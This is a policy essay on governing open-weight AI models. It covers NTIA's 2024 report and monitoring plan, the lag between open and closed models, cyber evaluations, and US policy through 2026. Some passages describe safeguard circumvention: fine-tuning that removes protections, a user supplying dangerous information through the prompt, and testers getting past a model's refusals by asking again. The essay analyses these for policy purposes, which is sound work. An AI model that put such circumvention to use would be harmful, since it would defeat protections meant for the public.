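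The leading developers had meanwhile become more cautious about their own models. In March 2024 MIRI had expected near-future models to reach the third level of Anthropic's safety policy, which requires stronger security and protection against misuse. Anthropic applied that level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it could not rule out that the model needed it. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, also as a precaution. Both companies were therefore relying on filters and monitoring, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded copy, though neither decision proves that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

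### Safeguards that survive publication

A safeguard that fine-tuning couldn't remove would resolve much of the conflict. MIRI had called research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning promising, but cautioned that it wouldn't make a model that already had dangerous capabilities safe.

One way around that problem is to keep the dangerous material out of the model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with text about hazardous biology filtered out. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted extensive fine-tuning on the missing material, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This is a large improvement on a safeguard that someone can remove for $200. However, the filtered models could still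 use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user could get around part of the protection by connecting one to a good search tool.

Filtering seems to work less well for biological design tools. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) tested Evo 2, Evo's successor, whose developers had again left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Fine-tuning on viral data restored some of the missing ability to make predictions about these viruses, including one that was not in the new data. The recovery was modest, but it supports what the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had inferred from the first Evo. A developer can filter its own training data, but much of the same data remains in public databases.

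In August 2025 OpenAI had to apply its advice to NTIA to its own model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level in both areas. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available.

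This is close to the test MIRI had asked for, and far more informative than testing a model with its safeguards on. But OpenAI designed the test, set the danger level and made the decision. It also could only try the methods it knew about in 2025, while anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can keep trying new ones.

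## What NTIA decided, and what became of it

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the president to leave developers free to publish weights for now, and to build the government's ability to tell when that should change.

In practice this position favored publication, because NTIA's rule was that developers may publish while the evidence is missing. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted restrictions, as the Stanford and Princeton researchers had asked. NTIA justified this by arguing that a ban on releasing these models would also cut off much of the research that could show whether a ban is needed. That is true of research by outsiders who need the weights, although structured access would let some of it continue. The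 argument is weaker for evidence of real misuse, which publication produces only by letting the misuse happen.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three approaches. The first was for the government to restrict the weights of certain models by banning their publication, controlling their export, requiring a licence or making developers release them in stages. This might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone seeking a biological weapon, and slow down rival countries that build on American models. But NTIA expected restrictions to hinder outside research on safety and bias, and perhaps to drive investment and talent abroad. The risks would also remain if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. NTIA accepted that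 narrow restrictions would do less harm than broad ones.

At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or promote openness, for example through subsidies or its own purchasing. This would burden developers least and might help universities regain ground they had lost to companies in AI research. But officials would learn less about the risks and have fewer ways to respond if a published model turned out to be dangerous.

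NTIA chose monitoring, which kept restrictions available for later. It acknowledged that monitoring needs experts in many agencies, may force companies to disclose trade secrets, and could use up public money without reducing the risks much. Its *Recommendations* chapter, which sets out the plan, also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, a serious problem because waiting for evidence is prudent only if someone is collecting it.

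### How the findings compare with the comments

On competition, NTIA agreed with a16z that open weights make it easier for new companies to build products on models. But it thought they were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, where the cost of computing power keeps most firms out. It also described how openness can help a dominant company. A firm that gives away a model early can make its technology the standard, benefit from free improvements by outside programmers, and sell licences later. Customers would see a wide choice of products while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

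On security, NTIA agreed that open weights help outside researchers and defenders. It added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, so less of the benefit depends on publishing the weights. It could not say how much open weights would increase the danger of cyberattacks. Attackers already had free hacking tools, and NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords.

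NTIA also called the added biological risk unclear, but in one place it wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered any advantage over information on the internet. The experiments available in 2024 were too small to support a claim that firm. NTIA was more careful about later models, especially any trained on confidential or specially selected data about weapons. It also said that sufficiently capable biological design tools should be part of the discussion whatever their size, which addressed one of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's concerns.

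NTIA was more definite about sexual imagery, finding that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of fake intimate images of real people. But it also listed this harm among the arguments against restriction, because a rule for dual-use foundation models would not cover the small models that generate these images.

NTIA declined to say whether the risks of open weights exceeded the benefits overall. It left them unrestricted for the time being, as supporters of openness wanted. It also moved toward the position of those who wanted controls by officially treating licensing and limits on release as legitimate tools and proposing that the government prepare to use them.

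### How the monitoring would work

The plan is a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider those responses. NTIA would restrict access to models only where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Otherwise, it preferred measures that didn't restrict models, such as better filters against phishing or limits on dangerous materials.

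Developers of closed models would supply much of the evidence. Because these models usually gain new abilities first, NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable ones and to require audits where it had the legal authority. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.

The appendix contains an example grid for the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. NTIA used it to illustrate the process and did not propose its thresholds as policy. Officials would first determine how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. They would then look up their options in the grid. In the version below, "models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific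 materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the services through which customers fine-tune closed models.

| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
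| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under the grid, if a model lets someone with a specialised master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could make it, the government would consider restricting only the materials. If the master's graduate needed heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. But if an average adult could make the weapon from those regulated materials,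 the government would consider restricting only the models, presumably because the rules on the materials are already strict.

The grid is useful because it makes officials consider the materials before they restrict a model. But its results depend heavily on which column officials choose, and the right column is hard to determine. For example, Active Site's laboratory trial with novices appeared in 2026 but tested models from mid-2025. The grid also omits a model's benefits, which NTIA said officials should weigh.

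A bigger problem, which NTIA had admitted, is that the evidence might arrive only after a model's release, because that is when researchers study most models. A decision to restrict weights would then come too late for the open-weight model that prompted it, and would help only with later, more capable models.

### The policymaking runway

NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning for open-weight ones. It wanted the government to measure the time between an ability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight models, which it called the "policymaking runway." This only works if someone tests the closed models promptly and the runway is longer than the time the government takes to act.

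In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. He estimated how far behind each open-weight model was by counting the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that led the open-weight field, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown by a day each day since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier releases were two to six months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

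Other estimates are mostly a little longer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. This difference would be expected if some developers train their models to do well on public tests, so rankings based on those tests may understate the lag.

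For policy, the lag in a particular dangerous skill matters more than the average lag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. It was also tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the simulated networks had no active defenders, and that the results do not predict how soon open models will match two closed models that made unusually large gains in April 2026. In October, Epoch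 AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

The safeguards on the open models barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices suggest that NTIA underestimated how much open weights could affect the market for advanced models, even though closed models still lead it.

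These runways are much shorter than the year and a half that the Center for AI Policy estimated in 2024. NTIA took nine months after Biden's order to produce a report that contained only advice. A 93-day runway starting the day he signed the order would have ended before NTIA published its request for comment. Officials might gain some time by testing closed models before release, since Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score privately before the public sees it. But a government that wants to use a runway of three to seven months has to agree on its thresholds and legal powers beforehand.

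For some models there may be no lead time. Evo's developers published its weights from the start, so nobody could have learned of its abilities by studying a closed version first. The same is true when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on specialised data that no closed developer has used.

By late 2026 the cyber risk that NTIA had called unclear was easier to demonstrate. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The finding shows what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, but not how many attackers were doing it or how much less they could have done with a closed one.

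### Federal policy since the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after NTIA's report. This ended the order's requirement that companies report to the government on their largest models. Those reports would have supplied some of the evidence NTIA wanted.

A week earlier, the Commerce Department had announced the first US export controls on model weights. They covered the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, whereas a16z had feared that open models would be restricted more than closed ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

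In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House moved close to the third of NTIA's options. It left the decision to publish weights with the developer and said that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It called for better access to computing power for startups and academics, and told NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan also kept some monitoring: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, would evaluate leading models for national security risks.

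CAISI has since done part of what NTIA proposed by measuring the gap between open and closed models. It assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. NTIA also proposed deciding in advance how capable an open-weight model would have to be before the government acted, and a comparison with closed models can't settle that.

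An executive order on 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary system for vetting advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy and reported that it would not apply to open-weight models. In *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported that the government may get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities are expected to be tested. Xinhua added that open-weight models might have to be reviewed later if their abilities jumped.

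The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. NTIA had recommended criteria for this kind of test. Testing closed models first does make some sense, since NTIA wanted to use them as an early warning. A better argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American review would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, and would burden American open-weight developers, who are already further behind.

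The two sides disagree about what this policy does for defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the AI-safety non-profit SaferAI called this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as criminal groups can. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a real example of the benefit that a16z and others claimed in their July 2026 letter. But Papadatos is right that a defence can't help organisations under attack until it reaches them, and many are slow to update their systems.

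Washington has been more willing to act against Chinese models, but only in limited ways. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government was relying on measures such as bans on government purchases, which are narrower than putting the models' developers on the Entity List, a step it had not taken. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had wanted export controls ready for the worst cases, but they work poorly once anyone can download a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

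Open weights have had little place in the administration's wider technology strategy. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left them off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The following month, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that government policy on open weights had received surprisingly little attention. He wanted the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable ones were Chinese. Software companies were still worried about restrictions in December, when Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect that access, arguing in part that open-weight models lower costs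 across many industries.
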